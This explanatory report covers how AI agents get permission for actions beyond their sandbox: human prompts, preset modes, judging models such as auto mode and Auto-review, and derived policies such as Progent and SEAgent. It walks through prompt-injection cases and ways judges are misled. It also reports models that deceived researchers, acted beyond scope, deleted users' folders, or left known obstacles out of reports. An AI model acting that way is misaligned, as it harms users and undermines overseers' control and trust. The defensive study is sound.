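A sandbox fixes most of an agent's permissions before the agent starts, but some tasks require actions outside those limits. An agent may need to download a package, change a file outside the project, or send a refund. Developers have four main ways to decide on such actions during a run. They can ask a person each time, apply rules that the user chose beforehand, have a second model judge each action, or derive a policy from the user's request.

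### Asking a person

In October 2025, Claude Code could read files by default, but it paused for approval before changing anything or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who constantly have to click "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic responded by sandboxing the shell, so that the user gets a prompt only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced prompts by 84%.

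A sandbox also removes most of the approval prompts in Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

People approve nearly all the remaining requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

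In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

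The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers who were. But low stakes can't easily explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, a decline we would expect from habituation.

Users do push back when Claude presents a plan for a whole job, rejecting it 39% of the time. A plan gives users more to disagree with, but it also comes once and describes the job in terms they can judge.

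Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox.

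### Modes chosen in advance

A permission mode is a named set of rules that the user picks for a session. Products use different names, but most have some version of these four:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | In the refund job |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | read and search | it can find the double charges but can't refund them |
| Plan | read, then present a plan | the employee sees the proposed refunds before any money moves |
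| Workspace-write | also edit the project and run local commands | it can write the scripts and letters, but has to ask before contacting the payment company |
| Full access | anything the user's account can do | it can send every refund, right or wrong |

Codex's `:workspace` profile is a workspace-write mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six modes for Claude Code, including `plan`, `acceptEdits` and `bypassPermissions`. According to the handbook, Claude Code guards against projects from strangers by starting the session in manual mode if a project's own settings file sets `bypassPermissions`, which skips permission prompts.

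Modes add almost no delay and don't depend on a second model's judgment, but they treat very different actions alike. For example, workspace-write mode stops both a harmless download and a leak of customer data, and a person then has to tell them apart. If the harness refused both instead of asking, the agent couldn't finish many ordinary jobs.

Specific rules can make up for some of this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the user's rules about which actions to refuse and which to ask about before any model judges the action. A company can therefore forbid a few actions outright and leave the rest to a more flexible method.

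### A second model that judges each action

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced a model that answers most approval prompts in place of the user. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default on several of its plans in August. It works as follows:

1. The harness immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits to files inside the project.
2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the judging model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
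3. The judging model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
4. If it objects, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes a final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

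Anthropic leaves the agent's explanations out of the judge's input because a persuasive one could lead the judge to a bad decision, and leaves out tool results because they may contain prompt injections. In its tests, including both made the judge worse at catching actions that went too far. Without this information, however, the judge can't check where the details of a call came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

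The judge has to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found another way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. According to OpenAI, a user can overrule a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

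### How often the judges are wrong

The developers tested their judging models on several kinds of actions. A dash means that the test didn't measure that kind of error.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
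| Auto mode, the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Auto-review, requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Auto-review, artificial cases of going too far | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review, artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

The 17% is the most realistic figure for mistakes by a well-meaning agent, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 0.9% may include some correct denials, since OpenAI's staff could have approved a risky request without thinking about it.

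To illustrate these rates, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The 10 is an assumption, because Anthropic hasn't published the real proportion.

| Decider | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| A person who catches as many as the testers did | 8 or 9 | unknown |
| Auto mode's quick first pass alone | fewer than 1 | 84 |
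| Auto mode with both passes | about 2 | 4 |

The second pass lets about one more dangerous action through and avoids 80 unnecessary blocks. Of the 1,000 actions, auto mode blocks about 12, four of them wrongly. If only one action were dangerous, auto mode would still wrongly block about four, so most blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

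The comparison with a person is rough because the testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas auto mode's 17% comes from real mistakes that are harder to recognize. On the testers' commands, auto mode blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Adding an inattentive person's review to auto mode's would therefore have helped very little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes, and it concedes that someone who carefully checks every action may be safer without auto mode.

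In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

An outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope was not. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't (20%). Edits to project files were a major cause of the misses, because they never reach the judge. Every request was deliberately ambiguous, so a typical user should expect much lower error rates.

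Judging models do better against prompt injection, although the agent's own model can matter more. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against every model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still had an average success rate of only 0.09%, so the judge had few attacks to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and the test left out both companies' protections for web browsing.

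### Judging a command by its effects

Most judging models read a command without seeing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command removes only the build files in one project but removes the source code and its history in another. A judge that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

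A system called Caper first runs the agent's command in a container with no network access. It saves a copy of the container beforehand and records the command's system calls. Software condenses the record into a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A judging model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

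Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a benchmark of risky coding requests, and on 102 tasks of their own in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of their own tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden behavior | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
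| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the judge was gpt-5.6-luna, so the auto mode result doesn't show how well Anthropic's models would do. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the approval method. Their results suggest that the judge was limited mainly by the information it had. When the same judge had to predict a command's effects from the code, harm from hidden behavior fell to 3.9%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it couldn't predict their effects with certainty.

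Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container. It could restore a damaged file of charges but couldn't reverse a payment, so it suits programming better than issuing refunds. A program could also do no harm during the trial run and cause harm later, and neither benchmark tested this.

Caper's decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds. At that rate, a run of 300 shell commands would spend about 16 minutes waiting for approval, while Unsloth's Linux sandbox would add about 15 seconds. The same judge took 3.3 seconds without the report, so Caper did not slow the decisions down. Auto mode limits such delays by letting many actions skip the judge, which reasons step by step only when its first pass flags an action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

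Using a judge also means trusting another model. During testing, OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review isn't a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or cause damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

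### Deriving a policy from the request

A model can instead write rules for the task, which ordinary software then applies to every tool call. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and forbid everything else.

In the main example, the user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week".

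1. From the request alone, a model writes a policy that allows only a search for emails from Alice with that title.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack. The model proposes adding three tools to the policy. This expands what the agent can do, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
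4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for this and proposes allowing `send_email`, that is another expansion and needs approval.
5. The agent posts the summary, which the policy allows.

A program called an SMT solver, which works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, tells expansions from narrowings. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

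*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy does not allow anything the old one forbade, so the agent's permissions can never grow without approval, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policy.

The useful expansion in step 2 and the dangerous one in step 4 both come from text in an email, and the solver doesn't determine whether an expansion is legitimate, so something else has to. Shi and colleagues let the developer choose between a person, automatic approval and automatic refusal. Only 6% of policy updates in their tests were expansions, so a person would make far fewer decisions than if they had to approve every action.

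### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents do everyday jobs in banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. An attacker plants instructions in the data that the tools return, for example by putting an instruction to send money in an email. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds.

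| Agent's model | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o wrote the policies in all three cases. Progent left the completion of ordinary tasks unchanged or reduced it slightly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 39.9% is mostly of historical interest. Newer models resist far more attacks on their own, as the Trajectory Labs test showed, so a derived policy stops fewer additional attacks.

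Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so its protection depended partly on trusting GPT-4o not to propose bad ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that text from an attacker could lead an update to loosen the policy. When the policy never changed after the first request, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this person was security-conscious and would reject bad recipients. The 1,053 testers are a reason to doubt that most users would be so careful.

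Permission rules need to cover a tool's arguments as much as its name. AgentDojo includes a simpler defense in which a model picks the tools for a task and removes the rest. This defense stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only allow or block a whole tool.

Progent also doesn't protect against an attack that changes only what the agent tells the user, such as a false summary of an email. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

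### Other ways to derive a policy

CapScope, a system for coding agents, decides what is allowed earlier than Progent does. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) explains that CapScope sets the agent's maximum authority for the whole task before the agent has read any project files or tool results. A malicious file can't influence this maximum, but CapScope has to predict what the task will need. If the agent hands part of the work to a helper, it has to request a share of its own authority for the helper.

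MiniScope chooses among OAuth scopes, the broad permissions that online services offer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it takes into account that some scopes contain others and looks for the set with the lowest total weight. For example, suppose the refund job needs to read charges and issue refunds. If `charges.read` has a weight of 1, `refunds.write` has a weight of 4, and `payments`, which contains both, has a weight of 10, MiniScope would choose the first two, for a total of 5. Two sets could tie for the lowest weight, a case MiniScope's developers don't discuss. The result also can't be more precise than the scopes themselves, so `refunds.write` would still cover every order.

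CaMeL derives both permissions and a plan from the user's request. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the plan fixes the order of the steps and how data moves between them, so untrusted text can't change either. In the refund job, the plan might be to find pairs of charges, refund one of each pair and write to the customer. Instructions injected through an email could not add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger.

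A fixed plan isn't enough by itself. An attacker could still try to change the data that a planned step uses, such as the address for a letter, so software has to track where each piece of data came from. FIDES, a related system, labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. It could then refuse to send a letter to an address from an untrusted email.

Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how well it completes tasks. The plan must also already include a branch for unusual cases, such as a customer with three charges, before the agent has seen any data.

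### The refund job under each decider

Suppose the agent's first search finds 43 groups of charges, and the agent doesn't notice that three customers each placed two identical orders on purpose. One customer has also sent an email telling the agent to refund order 9999, which isn't a duplicate. The agent has a `refund` tool that takes an order number and an amount.

| Decider | The three double orders | Order 9999 | Delay |
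|---|---|---|---|
| A person, asked about each refund | might notice, if the prompt shows the orders | might notice, but is less likely to after dozens of prompts | 44 interruptions |
| A fixed mode | treats them like the other refunds | treats it like the other refunds | almost none |
| A judging model like auto mode's | can't check them without the search results | can't tell it from the other refunds | probably seconds per refund |
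| A derived policy | allows them if they are on the approved list | refuses or asks, because it isn't on the list | one approval |

The judging model does poorly here because Anthropic designed it to ignore tool results. The user never mentioned order numbers, so all 44 refunds look like the agent's own choices, and the judge might allow them all or block them all. It would be much more useful against an attempt to upload the customer list, since nothing in the user's request calls for that. If the user typed the approved order numbers into the conversation, the judge could check the refunds against them.

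With Progent, the agent would start with permission only to read the March charges. After the search, the model would propose allowing refunds on the 43 orders it found. The employee would review the proposal and could remove the three double orders before approving the rest. Software would then check each refund against the approved list without consulting a model. The employee would have to step in again only for something new, such as a third charge to the same customer.

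This approach also gives the employee more useful information. A prompt to refund $35 on one order looks the same whether the refund is right or wrong, but a list that shows the items and times of each pair of orders gives the employee a chance to spot the three that don't belong. The whole job might have to wait an hour for the employee's review, but the employee does it only once, before any money moves.

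## Where do open-ended tasks strain these designs?

The refund job is easy to write rules for because the request largely determines what the agent needs. Before the agent starts, the employee knows that it will read the March charges, send refunds and write letters, and is missing only the order numbers.

Suppose the shop's owner instead asks the agent to find out why customers are leaving and fix the problem. The agent finds in the sales records that the shop has been losing repeat customers since May. Many of their emails complain about late parcels, and the delivery records trace most of those parcels to one courier. The agent could now correct the delivery dates on the website, send vouchers to the affected customers or move orders to another courier. Each remedy needs different access, and nobody could have listed that access at the start, because the cause might equally have been a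 broken checkout page.

The steps of an open-ended task, and therefore the permissions it needs, become known only as the work proceeds. Bounded tasks differ only in degree, since even the refund job turned up three double orders that nobody expected. Repairs are often open-ended. In TheMCPCompany's Azure tasks, for example, a user might report only that an app was stuck. General tools suit such work because nobody has to foresee the steps, but permissions are hard to write in advance when the steps are unknown.

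### Permissions for a vague request

The instruction "fix it" doesn't specify whether the agent may spend money or edit the website. If a policy derived from it allowed every plausible remedy, the agent could also change prices and write to every customer. A policy that allowed only reading the sales records would prevent the agent from reading any complaints.

Narrow policies can block useful work even on small tasks. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of GitLab issue 745. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and decides to summarize both. The user would probably welcome that, but a strict policy derived from the request would cover only issue 745.

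Progent requires approval for each expansion of the policy. This suited the short, everyday jobs in its tests, which rarely needed an expansion. The owner's task would probably need one at almost every discovery, and each expansion would be based partly on text that strangers wrote.

A safer method is to clear the agent's context and derive a new policy whenever the task changes, so that earlier untrusted text can't influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the agent then loses what it has learned. In the shop, it would have to forget the complaints that led it to the delivery records.

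The owner could instead let the agent read broadly and require approval once it has a diagnosis and a proposed remedy. A proposal to send 200 customers a $10 voucher is much easier to judge than a request for permission to "fix it". OpenAI's network rules for its own use of Codex are a similar compromise. Neither arrangement requires anyone to predict the whole task, but letting an agent read broadly carries its own risk.

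### Harmless permissions that combine

Willison's term "lethal trifecta" describes an agent that has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may follow it by sending the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft:

| What the agent lacks | What remains possible |
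|---|---|
| Private data | an injected instruction can make the agent send messages, but they contain no secrets |
| Untrusted content | the agent can leak data by mistake, but no stranger's text can instruct it to |
| Outside communication | an injected instruction can mislead the agent or damage records, but can't get data out |

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, gives email as the standard example. A mailbox contains sensitive information, receives text from strangers and can send messages, so an agent with full access to it has the whole trifecta. The shop's agent gets the same combination in stages. It reads the sales records, then the customers' emails, and then needs to send vouchers. Each step is reasonable, and the owner might approve all of them without noticing that together they give the agent all three.

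Thoughtworks argues that no sandbox removes this problem, because data can leave through any site the agent is allowed to contact, and an agent that can contact nothing can't do much useful work. It recommends a strict list of permitted sites and monitoring that lets people step in when an agent behaves unusually. But in February 2026 it considered the monitoring tools immature and advised against connecting such agents to sensitive data at all.

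Rules that depend on the agent's history, such as Strands Box's, can remove the third element once the agent has the other two. In the shop, such a rule would also stop the agent from sending vouchers. The owner could make an exception for a tool that sends a fixed letter to addresses in the customer database. The agent could then choose who gets a voucher, but it couldn't write to a stranger or include another customer's details in the letter.

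The combination is harder to spot when it is spread over several agents. Suppose one agent reads the customers' emails and writes its findings to a shared file. A second agent reads the file and the payment records, and sends the vouchers. The first can't contact anyone outside, and the second never opens a stranger's email. A reviewer who checked each agent separately could approve both, yet an instruction injected through an email could reach the second agent through the file.

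Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such connections before the agents start work. The company's resources form a tree, with departments below the company and individual files or databases below the departments. The distance between two different resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, which is 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources in different departments are between 0.5 and 1 apart, while two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart. Each extra level divides the distance by four and *F* can at most double it, so a difference of one level always changes the distance more than sensitivity can.

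Parisel then looks for pairs of agents that "meet", either because one can write something the other can read or because they can message each other. When they share a file, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold the company sets, the method draws an arrow between them. In the shop, the first agent writes to the support department's file and the second reads the finance department's payment records, so the distance is at least 0.5. If the threshold were 0.5, the method would draw an arrow, and the company could require approval before the second agent acts on the file.

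The method also covers agents that approve other agents' access. An agent that can't read the payment records may still be able to let another agent read them, and an ordinary review of its permissions could miss this.

Parisel presents a theory without testing how many real attacks its arrows would predict. The arrows mark possible influence, so a company whose agents share many files could get more warnings than anyone can examine. The analysis also needs a list of each agent's permissions, and someone would have to repeat the analysis whenever an open-ended task added to the list.

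### Clicks without names

The courier in the example might offer only a website, with no tools or programming interface. An agent can still use the site by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, but a permission rule then has no named operation or argument to check.

This also undermines defenses that check the agent's plan. CaMeL, for example, has the agent write its plan as code and then analyzes that code. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, this approach assumes tools whose calls have a clear meaning. Analyzing a plan made of clicks and keystrokes would reveal little about what the agent will do.

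ceLLMate's checks on the messages between browser and website are the best remedy so far, but researchers still have to find a reliable way to turn a request in ordinary language into rules about those messages. An agent on an open-ended task may also reach a website whose messages nobody has described.

The owner can limit the damage by giving the agent its own account on the courier's website, with permission to view deliveries but not to change the contract. The courier's software then enforces those permissions, whatever the agent clicks. This works only if the courier offers such accounts. A restricted account would also help with an ordinary desktop program, where there may be no web messages to check.

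### Authority passed between agents

Agents often split a long task among helpers, or sub-agents, and every handover is another chance for the confused deputy problem to arise.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define the problem formally. Let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a request *q*. An agent exceeds its authority when it takes an action τ for which

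τ ∉ *T*(*q*)

The actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, each with its arguments. Sending a voucher to the wrong customer would therefore count, even if the task required other vouchers.

Their defense, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent and no agent can waive them. It works in three stages:

1. Before the system runs, someone labels each agent, tool and database with attributes relevant to security, and writes rules about which paths between them are valid.
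2. During the run, SEAgent records how information moves between the agents and tools, including across several rounds of conversation.
3. When an agent wants to act, SEAgent compares the path that led to the action with the rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

In the shop, a rule could require the owner's approval whenever a path leads from a customer's email to a payment. The rule would still apply if the agent that read the email passed the job to a helper, because SEAgent follows the path across both agents.

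Ji and colleagues report that none of the attacks in their benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent. These included prompt injections, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputy attacks. SEAgent completed as many ordinary tasks as an agent without protection. In tests with several agents, it raised the goal completion rate by up to 10.7% and reduced token use by more than 38%.

These results depend on the favorable assumptions that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to. The defense's stated scope doesn't include agents that exceed their authority on their own initiative, for example by switching couriers without asking.

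The definition is also hard to apply to an open-ended task. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T*(*q*) is often not known in advance. In the shop, *T*(*q*) isn't unique until the owner chooses a remedy, since vouchers and a new courier require different actions. SEAgent's labels and rules can reflect general judgments about risky paths, but not what this request needs.

### Tools the agent writes for itself

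While looking for the cause, the shop's agent might write a script that matches complaints to deliveries and save it as `late_parcels.py`. It might later extend the script to send vouchers. A permission that named the script would then also cover sending vouchers, which nobody had considered when granting it.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare the instructions that agents pick up during a task, such as skills and tool descriptions, to code that a program loads while running. Web browsers load such code constantly and have several protections. A website can specify which outside scripts may run on its pages and check that a script hasn't changed since its developer approved it. The browser also isolates content from different sites. Agents lack reliable versions of these protections. A web page's owner also decides what it loads, while an agent may choose additional instructions itself.

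For skills from other people, Thoughtworks recommends the usual precautions for unverified software: installing them only from trusted sources, keeping to a fixed version and reviewing the code. These precautions help less with scripts the agent has just written. A fixed version shows that a script hasn't changed, but the script may have been wrong from the start.

Operating-system limits are a stronger answer because they apply no matter who wrote the program. Inside OpenAI's sandbox for Codex, a new script can't do anything the agent couldn't already do from the shell, so the agent can write new scripts without a review of each one.

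The protection ends if the script moves outside the sandbox. The owner might find `late_parcels.py` useful and schedule it to run every night from their own account, where it could read and change far more. A person should review a script before it runs with more permissions than its author had, and review it again after any change.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Some agents run for weeks and take on new jobs as messages arrive. If the shop's agent needs two hours to correct the delivery dates but keeps access to the website for 30 days, it has access it doesn't need for 718 hours. During that time, an attacker could use that access by injecting an instruction into an unrelated email.

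Thoughtworks recommends short-lived keys with narrow scopes, and Nono can end access after a single tool call. For an open-ended task, any time limit is a guess. A one-hour limit might cut the agent off halfway through an update to the website, while a one-week limit might leave it with access long after it has finished. Ending access when a step is complete would fit better, but something has to determine when that is, and if the agent does, it controls how long its own permission lasts.

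An instruction that the agent read in June, when it couldn't send money, may still be in its context or notes when it gets access to the voucher tool in July. Ending old permissions doesn't remove that text, so the owner would also have to clear it or have software track it, as SEAgent does.

OpenAI uses Codex's sandbox and Auto-review for its own persistent agents. It also controls them through trusted services, records their behavior, and gives each agent a separate identity, which makes it easier to cancel an agent's access without locking out the employee it works for.

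### Being able and being authorized

These defenses can reduce an agent's discretion, but an open-ended task always leaves some. An agent's permissions, which software enforces, can be broader than its authorization, which is what the user has agreed to. If the voucher tool allows up to $10 per customer, the software would let the agent send a voucher to every customer in the database, even though the owner may have wanted it to deal with the courier and spend nothing.

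The gap can cause harm without an attacker. According to *Будьте обрежені*, a Ukrainian news report from 24tv.ua, Codex deleted some users' home folders, where they kept documents and downloads, while running in full-access mode with automatic review turned off. Codex tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the home folder, then deleted the home folder itself by mistake. An OpenAI executive said this happened only in very rare cases and promised further safeguards. The full-access setting permitted the deletion even though the users hadn't authorized it.

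Codex's default limits on writing would have protected most of those files. They wouldn't protect the project files the agent is supposed to edit, so what happens to those depends on how the model uses its access. OpenAI describes the sandbox and training as complementary for this reason, with the sandbox limiting what Codex can reach and training guiding what it does there.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. After release, models have broader access, so alignment (the model's tendency to act as intended) and controls in the surrounding system matter more. The company also concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported security incidents in which test versions of their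 models reached external platforms.

Failing to stay within a request can now delay a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. It was also supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

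OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a finding from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions matter particularly in open-ended tasks, because the user often has only the agent's report to go by. If the agent couldn't change the courier's collection times and changed the dates on the website instead, the owner needs to know that the parcels are still late.

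Developers can test some of this before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects Auto-review's decisions, heeds warnings, and leaves a planted target alone while working on a difficult security problem. Such tests can show how a model behaves when the permitted route is blocked, though a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

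Even a well-trained model can't replace enforced limits, because training can't guarantee good behavior. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Training is most useful for choices that nobody can write a rule for, such as whether vouchers count as fixing the problem, but a firm limit on the total value of vouchers can be enforced regardless of what the model does.

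### Splitting the task into bounded ones

One could object that no agent should get the whole task in the first place. The owner could divide it into smaller jobs, each with permissions that someone can specify in advance:

| Job | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | read sales, deliveries and emails, with no outside communication | a report for the owner |
| Choose a remedy | none, because the owner decides | an approved plan |
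| Carry it out | only what the plan needs, in a new session without the emails | corrected dates, or vouchers for an approved list |

This division breaks up the lethal trifecta. The first agent reads private data and strangers' text but can't send anything out. The second can change the website or send vouchers but never sees the emails. Access also ends with each job, which helps keep permissions from lasting longer than they're needed.

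The owner has to be available between jobs and read the report carefully, because an injected instruction or a mistake in it could affect the plan. The second agent knows only what the report and plan contain. If the website turns out to get its delivery dates automatically from the courier, correcting them by hand won't work, and the task has to go back to an earlier stage.

Separation can also make agents less capable. IsolateGPT gives each tool its own compartment and language model, while a central planner assigns the work. In Ji and colleagues' tests, its task success fell by up to 34%, and on tasks with several tools it raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases. IsolateGPT divides a task by tool rather than by stage, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the owner would lose. SEAgent avoided the loss by tracking information instead of separating the tools, but its test tasks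 were much better defined than the owner's.

Splitting works worst when the agent has to change something to find the cause. Late parcels and lost customers might both result from something else, such as a rise in orders from remote areas. The surest way to find out would be to send some orders through another courier for a few weeks and compare the results. A coding agent can often test changes on a copy of the project in a sandbox, but the shop can test a new courier only on real orders. So the owner would have to give the first agent permission to make some changes, such as moving 100 orders, before anyone knew the remedy.
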